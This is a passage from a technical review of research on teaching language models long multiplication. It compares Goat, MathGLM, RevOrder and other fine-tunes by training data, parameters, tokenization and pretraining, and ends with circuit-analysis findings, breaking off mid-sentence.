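- 5,000 examples of finding a given digit in a number
- 5,000 examples of joining a digit or two to the left of a number

In each set of 5,000 examples, 30% were set aside for testing. The model then trained on 1,800 complete multiplications, with every step in words, and got 42.1% right on a test of another 200. A version trained only on the complete multiplications got 13.5%, so practising the parts helped.

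The low final score is odd because, before the last stage, the model scored between 99% and 99.8% on each of those parts. If it had kept that accuracy throughout a five-digit problem, it would have got about 91% right. It may have forgotten some of what it had learned, or lost track of its place in the long working. Goat answered even longer problems of this kind directly, so a model with enough training data doesn't need such small steps here.

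Ben Slama and Armetta write that their model can adapt to situations beyond its training data, but they report no results for numbers longer than six digits. Rivadeneira Quintero tested longer numbers. As a comparison for the agent-written weights, a LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 25,600 additions of up to 12 digits. It scored 91.5% within that range, 13.0% on 13 to 20 digits, and 0% on longer numbers. For multiplication, fine-tunes of Qwen and Gemma were trained on numbers of up to six digits and got 1.3% and 2.1% of longer products right.

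The agent's own additions to these models gave exact products of up to 20 digits, although it too could run the models only on numbers of up to six digits. Rivadeneira Quintero didn't let it fit any weights to the answers of example problems, but it had instructions describing designs that had worked in earlier sessions. The method therefore replaced training data with knowledge of the algorithm.

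### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The model writes its own solutions, and training makes those that end in the right answer more likely. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached over 90% accuracy on three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by four-digit multiplication within 100 updates, but when it was trained only on five-digit by five-digit problems, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates.

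In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own correct solutions, so it improved quickly on problems it could already solve occasionally but made no progress on harder ones. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tune started from a model of the same family and size, but it multiplied five-digit numbers well because its training examples supplied the working.

### Comparing the amounts of data

The table sets the fine-tunes that write out steps beside Goat. The example counts don't include repeated passes through the data.

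| Source | Base model | Training examples | Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Low | LLaMA-7B | about 1 million, four operations | 6D×6D | 96.8 |
| Shen, Shen and Zhu | TinyLLaMA 1.1B | 1.7 million, four operations | 6D×6D | 100 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90,000 per combination of lengths | up to 5D×5D | nearly 100 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | up to 40,000 | 4D×4D | 92 |
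| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | up to 40,000 | 4D×4D | 2.0 |
| Zhang-Li and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | longer factor 5 to 12 digits | 91.6 |
| Ben Slama and Armetta | Llama-3.2-3B | 1,800, plus about 8,100 on the parts | 4–6D×1D | 42.1 |

Later fine-tunes needed fewer than a million examples, at least when they covered multiplication alone. It is unclear how much of this reduction came from better steps, because Goat's million examples also covered other operations and English phrasing, and they weren't a measured minimum for multiplication. No study in the table trained LLaMA-7B on Goat's own problems with the digits reversed, which would have measured the reduction directly.

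### Does arithmetic training help with word problems?

Better arithmetic should help a model with word problems only when it chooses the right calculation but gets the wrong answer. Shen, Shen and Zhu tested this on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems in English. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the original solutions and on a version with the digits of the results reversed.

| | Original (%) | Reversed (%) |
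|---|---|---|
| Additions correct | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Subtractions correct | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Multiplications correct | 95.8 | 98.8 |
| All equations correct | 88.9 | 94.1 |
| Problems solved | 41.6 | 44.4 |

Calculation errors fell by 46%, but the share of problems the model solved rose by only 2.8 percentage points, or about 37 of the roughly 1,300 in the test. That gain is small enough that chance could have contributed. The model must have failed most of the remaining problems for other reasons, such as misreading the question. Reversal may not explain all of the improvement, because the new version also split long sums into pairs and included extra arithmetic training.

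In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025) generated 1.3 million exercises with Goat's method, adding fractions and percentages and limiting numbers to seven digits. They trained small models on these exercises first and then on GSM8K, using either the original 6,961 training solutions or about 175,000 that a larger model had written for the same questions.

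| Model | Original, without exercises (%) | Original, with exercises (%) | Larger set, without exercises (%) | Larger set, with exercises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-Base | 7.7 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 21.4 |
| FlanT5-Large | 12.9 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7.9 | 7.4 | 21.4 | 25.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 | 7.1 | 19.9 | 24.3 |

The exercises raised every model's score by about four or five points when used with the larger set. With the original set, they slightly lowered the scores of the two larger GPT-2 models, even though those models made fewer arithmetic errors. Gangwar and colleagues think that training on arithmetic had made the models harder to adapt to other tasks, and that they needed more word problems to recover. Training on the exercises for more than two epochs did not help further.

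The gains were much larger on MultiArith, which has simpler problems. FlanT5-Large rose from 45.0% to 73.3% on it after training on the larger training set. When a problem is easy to understand, a wrong answer is more likely to come from an arithmetic mistake.

The training exercises might have included calculations from the test, so Gangwar and colleagues removed the test's calculations from the exercises, except those with single-digit numbers. FlanT5-Base's score fell only from 21.4% to 21.2%, and GPT-2's from 19.6% to 19.4%.

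Gangwar and colleagues also mixed the arithmetic exercises into a general training set of nearly a million instructions and answers. GPT-2 Large's score on GSM8K rose from 15.0% to 16.3%, but its average on a broader set of reasoning tasks fell from 19.0% to 18.0%. When they removed a tenth of the general examples to make room for the arithmetic, the GSM8K score dropped to 12.6%, below the model's score with no arithmetic exercises.

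## How many examples and parameters did reliable multiplication take?

Goat became reliable at multiplying two six-digit numbers after training 67 million parameters on a million examples, only some of them multiplications. MathGLM-2B trained 2 billion parameters on 50 million records and was reliable only up to three digits, though it had to answer directly, which is harder. Several other models passed 95% accuracy with fewer examples than Goat, and some of them had far fewer parameters than MathGLM-2B.

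### The models that passed 95%

Unlike MathGLM, Goat started from a pretrained model and writes out partial products. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) describes a model that started from random weights, as MathGLM did, but trained on written steps for 4-digit by 4-digit multiplication.

This model is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an older and simpler kind of network than the transformer. Its main layer covers 307 positions in the text, with 128 numbers at each, and connects every position to itself and all later ones. This gives 307 × 308 / 2 = 47,278 pairs of positions. Each pair has 128 × 128 parameters, and together they make up nearly all of the model's 775 million parameters.

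The steps are more detailed than Goat's. For 1394 × 8618, the model splits both numbers by place value, writes out all 16 products and adds them in one step to get 12013492. A pair of digits such as "3×5" is a single token, so the model only has to look up the product. It got 96.9% of 1,000 held-out problems right, the same as Goat's score on 4D×4D.

It used far more data to get there. The training set held three quarters of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and the paper reports 100 million training sequences, so each pair came up once or twice on average. The paper also gives a total of 307 million tokens, which would make only a million sequences of 307 tokens each. The larger count is more plausible, because a million sequences in the reported 17 hours of training would be only 16 per second, which is slow for a fast graphics card. If the larger count is right, the model trained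 on a hundred times as many examples as Goat. We can't attribute the whole difference to pretraining, because the two networks are also of different kinds.

The table lists the models that reached 95% on numbers of equal length, with at least two digits each.

| Model | Starting point | Parameters | Trained | Examples | Written steps | Longest reliable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goat | LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 67 million | 1 million, four operations | yes | 6D×6D (96.8%) |
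| RevOrder | TinyLLaMA | 1.1 billion | probably all | 1.7 million, four operations, mainly division | yes | 6D×6D (100%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | all | 90,000 per combination of lengths, all multiplication | yes | 5D×5D (nearly 100%) |
| Deng and colleagues, with steps | GPT-2 Small | 117 million | probably all | 808,000 per length, all multiplication | yes | 9D×9D (100%) |
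| Deng and colleagues, steps removed | GPT-2 Small | 117 million | probably all | 808,000 per length, all multiplication | only during training | 9D×9D (99%) |
| MLP | random weights | 775 million | all | 100 million, all multiplication | yes | 4D×4D (96.9%) |
| Bai and colleagues, steps removed | random weights | two layers | all | 80,800, all multiplication | only during training | 4D×4D (100%) |
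| MathGLM-2B | random weights | 2 billion | all | 50 million, five operations | no | 3D×3D (98.3%) |
| MathGLM-500M | random weights | 500 million | all | 50 million, five operations | no | 2D×2D (99.9%) |
| MathGLM-100M | random weights | 100 million | all | 50 million, five operations | no | 2D×2D (99.7%) |

The last column depends partly on what the researchers tested. RevOrder's training included products of two eight-digit numbers, but Shen, Shen and Zhu report no results for numbers of equal length above six digits. Goat's training stopped at products of 12 digits, so 6D×6D is the largest equal-length multiplication in its range. Within that range, it still fell below the threshold on 4D×8D, at 88.1%.

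MathGLM-2B scored 94.9% on 4D×4D, just short of the 95% line. Shen, Shen and Zhu count 1,000 problems in the test, so one more correct answer would have raised the score to 95%. With a test of that size, chance alone can move a score near 95% by more than a point in either direction. Goat's scores of 96.7% to 97.8% on three to six digits are just far enough above the line for us to be fairly confident that it is reliable there.

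The table omits the fine-tunes by Wu and colleagues and by Ben Slama and Armetta because they fell short of 95%. Zhang-Li and colleagues' model passed 95% at two lengths, but on so few problems that the true figure could easily be lower.

### Trained parameters

The number of parameters that Goat trained follows from its LoRA settings. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so each of the four attention matrices in a layer has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 64, LoRA adds 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 trained parameters to each matrix. With four matrices per layer and 32 layers, the total is

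524,288 × 4 × 32 = 67,108,864

or about 1% of LLaMA-7B. A single layer of LLaMA happens to have exactly this many parameters in its own attention matrices.

Fine-tuning Goat trained about 67 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model. The model still uses the frozen 99% for every token it writes, so the trained count doesn't measure how many parameters multiplication takes. The count also depends on the LoRA rank that Liu and Low chose, and they give no results for other ranks. Each unit of rank adds 1,048,576 parameters, so rank 8 would have meant 8.4 million.

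None of the studies described so far varied LoRA rank and the number of examples together for multiplication. Doing so would show whether more examples can make up for a lower rank, or whether multiplication needs some minimum rank regardless of the data.

MathGLM provides more evidence about model size, because Yang and colleagues trained four sizes on the same 50 million records. On 2D×2D problems, the 10-million-parameter model got 85.8% right and the 100-million-parameter model got 99.7%, so the size needed for 95% accuracy is somewhere between them. On 3D×3D problems, it is between 500 million parameters (93.7%) and 2 billion (98.3%).

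These ranges apply only to direct answers after ordinary training on MathGLM's mixture of operations. When the training data included written steps, GPT-2 Small was big enough for 9D×9D, and Bai and colleagues' two-layer model was big enough for 4D×4D. The training method therefore affects how many parameters are needed at least as much as the length of the numbers.

### Why a million examples is an upper limit

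Liu and Low chose a million examples because the training loss (the model's average error in predicting each token) had stopped falling by then, not because smaller datasets had failed. They note that the stopping point also depends on settings such as the batch size and learning rate.

The loss is averaged over every token of every kind of problem, so it is only a rough indicator of multiplication accuracy. Many tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict, such as copied digits, plus signs and zeros. Accuracy on multiplication could have passed 95% well before the overall loss levelled off, while the model was still improving at division. A million examples were enough for reliable 6D×6D multiplication in Goat's format, but far fewer might have been enough.

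Multiplication also made up only part of the million. If, for illustration, a quarter of the examples were products of two numbers with at least two digits each, the 25 combinations of lengths that add up to 12 digits or fewer would have had about 10,000 examples each on average. Training on one combination presumably helped the model with the others, since they all use the same steps.

The closest figure for any one of those steps is for eight-digit addition, where 100,000 examples were enough, or about 780 updates at 128 examples each. This too is an upper limit on the number needed, because Liu and Low don't report trying fewer.

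MathGLM-2B trained for 155,000 updates, about 20 times Goat's 7,800. Each update would have needed about 320 records to cover the whole dataset once. RevOrder's training was closer in length to Goat's, at 10,200 updates (three passes through 1.7 million equations in batches of 500). Its smaller set of 500,000 equations, which was enough for a perfect score up to 5D×5D, would have needed 3,000 updates with the same batch size and number of passes.

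### Training sets that were too small

Two studies used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters and written steps. On 4D×4D multiplication, Wu and colleagues reached 92% with at most 40,000 examples, and Zhu and colleagues came close to 100% with 90,000. This suggests that a model of this kind needs somewhere between 40,000 and 90,000 examples to be reliable at 4D×4D. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different steps, and Wu and colleagues started from a version of Qwen with extra training in mathematics.

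The smallest dataset that came close was Zhang-Li and colleagues' 5,000 multiplications, with which Llama 2 13B reached 91.6% accuracy on numbers of up to 12 digits. We can't infer from the shortfall of three or four points how many more examples the model would have needed, because accuracy doesn't always rise steadily with data. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, small models trained to write sums in the ordinary digit order levelled off at just over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. Models trained with the digits reversed needed far fewer examples.

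Counting examples can also be misleading, because some are much longer than others. Goat's full working for a four-digit by four-digit problem such as 4429 × 1397 has 136 digits and symbols. A million examples of this length would contain roughly 136 million tokens, though Goat's additions and subtractions are much shorter. Zhang-Li and colleagues' 5,000 multiplications contain 2.7 million tokens. That is 200 times fewer examples than the million above, but only about 50 times fewer tokens. The MLP's 100 million sequences would contain about 31 billion tokens.

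Zhang-Li and colleagues report that their multiplication data used 56.6% as many tokens as the previous best method. For addition and subtraction, which their model answers directly, the figure was 5.2%.

### Whether memorising could explain the scores

No model in the table could have reached its longest reliable length by memorising answers alone, except possibly the smaller MathGLM models on two-digit numbers. Even if all of Goat's million examples had been different 5D×5D problems, they would have covered only about 0.012% of the 8.1 billion possible pairs. A model that had only memorised these examples would have scored close to zero on a random test, but Goat scored 96.7%.

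Goat could have memorised the parts of a calculation more easily than the whole. Each partial product in a 4D×4D problem is a four-digit number multiplied by a single non-zero digit, followed by up to three zeros. Ignoring those added zeros, there are only 9,000 × 9 = 81,000 such products. A four-digit number has 3.7 non-zero digits on average, so 100,000 problems would contain about 370,000 partial products, or more than four for each possible one. That might be enough to memorise them.

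The same explanation fails for longer numbers. There are 8.1 million possible products of a six-digit number and a single digit. A million 6D×6D problems would contain about 5.5 million partial products, too few to cover them all even if none repeated. Goat's dataset must have contained far fewer problems of this length, yet the model was as accurate on 6D×6D as on 4D×4D. It also scored 99.7% on products of a 16-digit number and a single digit, of which there are about 8 × 10¹⁶.

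The addition results rule out memorisation even more clearly. There are 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, so the 100,000 training examples for eight-digit addition covered about one pair in 81 billion. LLaMA must have learned, or already had, a procedure that works for numbers it wasn't trained on, at least at those lengths.

The MLP's result is harder to interpret because its training set included so many of the possible problems. The 1,000 test problems weren't in it, but about three quarters of them would have appeared in it with the two numbers swapped. Swapping the numbers changes the working but not the final answer. The paper doesn't report separate scores for problems whose swapped version was also missing from the training set.

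### How errors add up

Written steps make each calculation easier, but they also give the model more chances to go wrong. If the smaller number has n digits, Goat writes up to n partial products and then does up to n − 1 additions, making 2n − 1 calculations in all. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the final answer is right with probability p^(2n − 1).

For 4D×4D, that means up to four partial products and three additions. Goat's score of 96.9% implies an accuracy per step of 0.969^(1/7), or about 99.55%. The same sum for the other lengths gives:

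| Problem | Steps | Goat's score (%) | Implied accuracy per step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D×3D | 5 | 97.8 | 99.56 |
| 4D×4D | 7 | 96.9 | 99.55 |
| 5D×5D | 9 | 96.7 | 99.63 |
| 6D×6D | 11 | 96.8 | 99.70 |
| 4D×8D | 7 | 88.1 | 98.21 |

These figures are approximate because some problems need fewer steps when a digit is zero, and because the calculation counts mistakes in copying or reading the question as errors in the steps. The errors may also not be independent, but the calculation doesn't require independence if p is the average accuracy of a step when all the earlier ones are right.

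Accuracy per step didn't fall as the equal-length problems got longer, even though each step involved longer numbers, which explains why the overall score stayed almost level from four digits to six. The exception was 4D×8D, which has as many steps as 4D×4D but had about four times the error rate per step.

Multiplying longer numbers takes more steps, so each step must be more accurate to reach 95% overall. Two 6-digit numbers take 11 steps, which requires 99.53% accuracy per step, while two 20-digit numbers take 39 steps and require 99.87%. Goat's accuracy on two 6-digit numbers was 99.70% per step. If it had been trained on longer numbers and kept that accuracy, it would have stayed above 95% up to nine digits.

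RevOrder's steps must have been more accurate still. Its model made no mistakes on 1,000 products of two six-digit numbers, which involve roughly 10,000 partial products and additions in total. With no errors in that many steps, the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 0.03% per step, a tenth of Goat's. At 0.03%, a model could do around 170 steps in a row without a mistake 95% of the time. That would be enough to multiply two 85-digit numbers, if longer numbers didn't make the steps harder.

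## What did the pretrained model contribute?

Liu and Low also fine-tuned five other open language models (Bloom, OPT, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia) on Goat's dataset, with the same settings they had used for LLaMA. All five struggled, even with adding long numbers, which LLaMA learned to do almost perfectly. LLaMA must therefore have had some advantage besides the dataset, either in how it splits numbers into tokens or in what it had learned from pretraining.

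The size of that advantage is hard to judge. Liu and Low report no accuracy figures for the other models, only that their training loss was significantly higher than LLaMA's. That comparison is unreliable because the models' tokens hold different numbers of digits. LLaMA predicts one digit at a time, while a model with three-digit tokens must predict three at once, so its loss per token would be higher even if it were just as good at arithmetic.

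### Tokenization as the explanation

Liu and Low believe that LLaMA did better mainly because it gives each digit its own token. The other five models don't, and four of them split even these short numbers inconsistently:

| Number | Bloom | OPT and GPT-J | GPT-NeoX and Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74815 | 748, 15 | 748, 15 | 7, 48, 15 |
| 7481 | 748, 1 | 7, 481 | 7, 481 |
| 748 | 748 | 748 | 7, 48 |

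OPT and GPT-J encode 748 as a single token but split 7481 into 7 and 481, so the model has to handle digit groupings that change as numbers get longer.

Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, tested the effect of tokenization separately. They trained a small model from random weights on web text mixed with additions of two-digit numbers. The model needed about 205 million training tokens to reach 90% accuracy on unseen sums when each number was a single token, but only 31 million when each digit was a separate token and nothing else changed. This supports Liu and Low's explanation, although the model with whole-number tokens also reached 90% accuracy with more training.

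Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also groups digits and was good at adding pairs of 16-digit numbers. The five models also differ from LLaMA in their pretraining. Hong and colleagues report that the final version of Pythia was trained on 286 billion tokens, while Liu and Low put LLaMA's total in the trillions. LLaMA could have learned more about numbers from the extra text.

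Using the same settings for every model may also have favoured LLaMA, because the best learning rate varies between models. In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments with small models, changing only the learning rate raised accuracy, averaged over the course of training, from 9.4% to 18.4%.

ChatGLM would have been a useful sixth model, since it also gives each digit its own token but was pretrained differently. If it had learned Goat's exercises as well as LLaMA did, the case for tokenization would be much stronger. Liu and Low noted how ChatGLM splits numbers but left testing it to future work. Yang and colleagues later fine-tuned ChatGLM for MathGLM, but only on word problems.

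### The missing control

A comparison with ChatGLM wouldn't show how much pretraining contributed to Goat's performance, because ChatGLM is pretrained too. The direct test would be to train a model with LLaMA's design and tokenizer, but random starting weights, on Goat's million examples. Liu and Low don't report such a test. LoRA would leave most of the random weights frozen, so a fair comparison would train every weight in both the random model and the pretrained one.

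MathGLM's arithmetic models started from random weights, but they can't serve as a control for Goat because they also differ from it in size, training data and the intermediate steps they write out. The closest substitutes are studies of much easier arithmetic, mostly addition.

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, models with 10.6 million to 124 million parameters learned basic arithmetic from random weights, so pretraining isn't necessary for it, but it did help. The paper reports that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were poor at arithmetic before fine-tuning, did reasonably well on some basic tasks after fine-tuning on only a small number of examples. The researchers attribute this to "skills" that the models had acquired in pretraining.

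They also found that writing answers with the lowest digit first, which helps models trained from scratch, can lower the accuracy of a pretrained model. One would expect this if fine-tuning builds on a skill the model learned from sums written the usual way. But in Zhang-Li and colleagues' experiments, reversing the digits made Llama 2 13B much better at multiplication.

### Pretrained and random weights on the same sums

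In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, from both starting points. The model had to add two numbers, each up to 260, in problems phrased as short English questions. They chose this range because GPT-2 has a single token for every number up to 520, so each answer is one token.

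They also trained GPT-2 Small from random weights. In some runs, they kept the pretrained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model) and randomised everything else.

| Model | Starting weights | Passes through the data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | pretrained | 50 | 99.74 |
| GPT-2 XL | random | 500 | 94.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | random | 700 | 53.95 |
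| GPT-2 Small | random, with pretrained embeddings | 700 | 100 |

The randomly initialised GPT-2 XL trained for ten times as long as the pretrained one and still made about 20 times as many mistakes. In GPT-2 Small, pretrained embeddings alone raised accuracy from 54% to 100% in each of five runs, with the rest of the network randomly initialised. For these sums, pretraining's useful contribution was a good representation of numbers, and the model could learn to add from the exercises.

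Zhou and colleagues traced the benefit of pretraining to waves in the number embeddings. As numbers increase, parts of their embeddings rise and fall with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with period 10 helps identify the last digit because it has the same value for 8, 18 and 108. Waves with longer periods indicate roughly how large a number is. To add 15 and 93, the fine-tuned model combines a rough estimate near 108 with information about the last digit.

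Removing these signals caused the expected mistakes. Without the fast waves in its attention layers, the pretrained GPT-2 XL got 78.4% of sums right, and its errors were all smaller than 6. Without the slow waves in its other layers, it got 35.9% right, and its errors were multiples of 10. The GPT-2 XL trained from random weights never developed the fast waves and could only estimate. Its wrong answers were all within 2 of the right one.

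These results probably overstate what LLaMA's embeddings could contribute to Goat. GPT-2 has to learn that the single token for 108 stands for a number ending in 8, whereas LLaMA reads the 8 as a separate token. Hong and colleagues found that extra help in representing numbers made a large difference to small models with whole-number tokens but little to those with digit tokens. Good representations of short numbers also weren't enough for Goat's exercises, since Zhou and colleagues found the same waves in GPT-J, one of the five models that struggled with Goat's data.

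The training set also differed from Goat's in containing 80% of all the sums in the range. A model could infer the remaining 20% from nearby sums, which may be why even a model trained from random weights reached 94%. Goat's examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible problems, so pretraining could matter much more for Goat.

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 XL to give direct answers to multiplication problems with products up to 10,000. The model reached 74.6% accuracy and used similar Fourier features. They didn't train a randomly initialised version on these problems, so the experiment doesn't measure how much pretraining helped with multiplication.

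### One model at several stages of pretraining

A comparison between pretrained and random weights covers only two amounts of pretraining. Hong and colleagues tested some amounts in between using OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved during pretraining. The checkpoints have the same design and tokenizer, so the main difference between them is how much text they were trained on. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA and tested them on problems that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

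They mainly studied a technique that pushes a model's representations of numbers into a helix during training. The results below come from the comparison runs without it. The figures in brackets are the numbers of tokens, in billions, on which the checkpoint had been trained.

| Task | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 999 | 7,000 pairs | 0.8% (9), 11.0% (42) |
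| Sums of two-digit numbers | 1,500 pairs, 3 passes | 5.3% (9), 18.0% (42), 56.6% (84) |
| Sums of two-digit numbers | 7,000 pairs, 10 passes | 61.9% (9), 98.9% (21) |
| Subtraction of two-digit numbers | small set, 3 passes | 14.4% (21), 27.3% (42), 50.2% (84), 96.4% (210), 100% (630) |

The first row is the closest to Goat's situation, because the 7,000 training pairs cover only 0.7% of the million possible pairs. The earliest checkpoint memorised every training sum but got almost no others right. It did worse than answering each question with the sum from the most similar training pair, which would have got 6.1% right. After training on the same 7,000 examples, the checkpoint pretrained on 42 billion tokens got 11.0% right, so the extra pretraining had made the examples more useful, but the model was still far from reliable.

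Later checkpoints generalised beyond the problems they were fine-tuned on. After fine-tuning on two-digit sums alone, the checkpoint pretrained on 630 billion tokens got 68.1% of three-digit sums right. The numbers in that test were all below 500, so every answer was a single token and the task was somewhat easier than the one in the first row. Even so, this checkpoint did far better than the early one, which failed on new three-digit sums even after fine-tuning on other three-digit sums.

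More fine-tuning can partly replace pretraining. With 7,000 two-digit pairs, the earliest checkpoint scored 11.3% after 3 passes through the data, 61.9% after 10 and about 95% after 30. It took roughly 7,000 updates to reach 90%, compared with 3,050 for the checkpoint that had seen 21 billion tokens. But these 7,000 pairs were most of the 8,100 possible two-digit sums, so repeating a small sample of long problems might not work as well.

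Hong and colleagues also measured when OLMo-2-7B learned to represent numbers and when it learned to use them. The geometry of its number representations reached half its final strength by 21 billion tokens of pretraining. Its ability to count forward from a number, tested with a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, reached half its final level later, between 84 billion and 210 billion tokens. Accuracy on two-digit subtraction after fine-tuning improved most over the same period, from 50.2% to 96.4%. Pretraining therefore seems to give a large model both good embeddings, which were all that GPT-2 Small needed, and an early ability to calculate. Fine-tuning works much better once that ability has begun to develop.

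The same paper has a little direct evidence on multiplication. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned two of the checkpoints on a mixture of addition, subtraction and multiplication, with products no larger than 999. They scored multiplication separately on problems that hadn't appeared in training in either order, so a model that had seen 12 × 31 got no credit for 31 × 12.

| Operation | 42 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens |
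|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.5% | 41.6% |
| Subtraction | 26.2% | 53.6% |
| Multiplication, neither order trained | 14.8% | 29.2% |
| Multiplication, all test problems | 49.9% | 68.4% |

Pretraining also helped on new multiplication problems, where accuracy doubled as the amount of pretraining doubled. The gap between the last two rows suggests that the model answered many of the other problems by recalling a product it had seen with the factors in reverse order.

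Results for addition still don't reliably carry over to multiplication. In a similar mixture, the helix technique raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points but lowered it on multiplication by 11 or 12. Adding a fixed number moves every point the same distance along the helix, but multiplication does not. A representation learned in pretraining may therefore help with addition but be of little use for multiplication.

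### Looking inside Goat

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested Goat on entity tracking rather than arithmetic. Entity tracking means keeping track of facts about the things mentioned in a text. A prompt lists seven objects and the boxes they are in, such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

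"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions, Goat-7B, FLoat-7B and Vicuna-7B. FLoat-7B was made for the study and trained on Goat's data without LoRA, so all the weights could change. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot.

| Model | Full model (%) | Only LLaMA's 72 heads (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66 | 66 | 100 |
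| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 97 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 88 |

Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points on a task unrelated to arithmetic. One possible reason is that Goat's written steps require a lot of copying from the right place earlier in the text, but Prakash and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

To find which parts of LLaMA do the tracking, they ran it on a prompt and then on a second one with different boxes and objects. They copied the output of selected attention heads from the second run into the first and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. They repeated this and dropped heads that made little difference, which left a circuit of 72 heads. Some find the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and the largest group uses it to look up the object.

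Prakash and colleagues kept only these 72 heads and replaced the output of every other attention head with its average (third column of the table). LLaMA lost no accuracy. Goat still scored 73%, or 89% of its full accuracy, while random sets of 72 heads scored about 1%. The heads that track objects in LLaMA therefore have the same function in Goat. FLoat, whose weights could all change during fine-tuning, gave nearly the same result, so LoRA's frozen weights don't explain why the heads kept this function.

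Prakash and colleagues searched for Goat's own circuit and found 175 heads doing the same kinds of work. This circuit includes 54 of the 72 heads in LLaMA's circuit, but only 27 of the 40 in the group that looks up the object, so the researchers' description of it as roughly containing LLaMA's circuit overstates the overlap. The circuits' sizes aren't directly comparable, because the method has no clear cut-off for how many heads to include, and the researchers started with 90 candidates for LLaMA and 200 for Goat before removing the unimportant ones.

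Many of the additional heads may already have been useful before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues kept only Goat's 175 heads in the original LLaMA, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, about two thirds of the improvement from arithmetic training. They suspect that some of LLaMA's other heads make the right answer less likely. Part of Goat's gain could therefore come from using LLaMA's existing heads better.

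They also copied the outputs of individual groups of heads from Goat into LLaMA while both read the same prompt. Replacing only the outputs of the heads that look up the object raised LLaMA's accuracy to Goat's level. The two models' internal signals are therefore similar enough that LLaMA can use Goat's, and the improvement comes mostly from Goat retrieving the object better.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened and extended mechanisms from pretraining, at least for tracking objects, but it is not direct evidence about multiplication. LLaMA could already track objects fairly well, and nothing in Goat's exercises favoured replacing the circuit that did so. Long multiplication, however, was the purpose of the training, and the model may have had much less to build on. Prakash and colleagues studied only one task and caution that other tasks and models may behave differently.

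*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits before and after fine-tuning on arithmetic itself. For addition and subtraction, fine-tuning added components mainly in the middle and later layers, and added and removed connections mostly in the middle layers. The circuits for multiplication and division changed in broadly the same way, with differences in detail. The removed connections suggest that fine-tuning can rewire the circuit for the trained task as well as strengthen it.

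## Are these amounts small enough to suggest reuse of existing skill?

If a model becomes good at a task after very little training, it probably had most of the skill already. Goat trained 67 million parameters on a million examples, far more than the handful of examples or few dozen parameters that are sometimes enough when fine-tuning draws on an existing skill. Models with random starting weights have also learned long multiplication from fewer distinct examples than Goat's million. The amounts alone therefore don't show that LLaMA could already multiply, though Goat may well have reused simpler skills that LLaMA had.

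### What LLaMA could have reused

"Reuse" can mean several things, and each leaves a different amount for the exercises to teach.

| What LLaMA already had | What the exercises had to supply |
|---|---|
| The whole procedure of long multiplication | How to read the questions and lay out the answers |
| Its parts: adding, multiplying by a single digit, copying | Which part to use when, and accuracy on long numbers |
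| General abilities, such as finding the right earlier digit in the text | All of the arithmetic |

The less LLaMA had, the more training Goat should have needed, so a very small amount of training would point to the top row.

LLaMA's score of zero after training on direct 4D×4D answers counts against part of that row. If LLaMA had a hidden ability to multiply such numbers without intermediate steps, that training should have brought it out. LLaMA could still have known how to multiply step by step, since its pretraining text presumably included some worked examples. Putting a few worked examples in LLaMA's prompt before any fine-tuning would be a simple check. Liu and Low did this with GPT-4 but don't report trying it with LLaMA.

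### Measuring what a model absorbs

The number of examples is a crude measure of training, because a model learns almost nothing from an example it can already answer. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring excess description length (EDL), the information that a model absorbs from its examples and can use on new ones.

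EDL is built from the model's loss on each example. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss is −ln p, in units called nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For n training examples,

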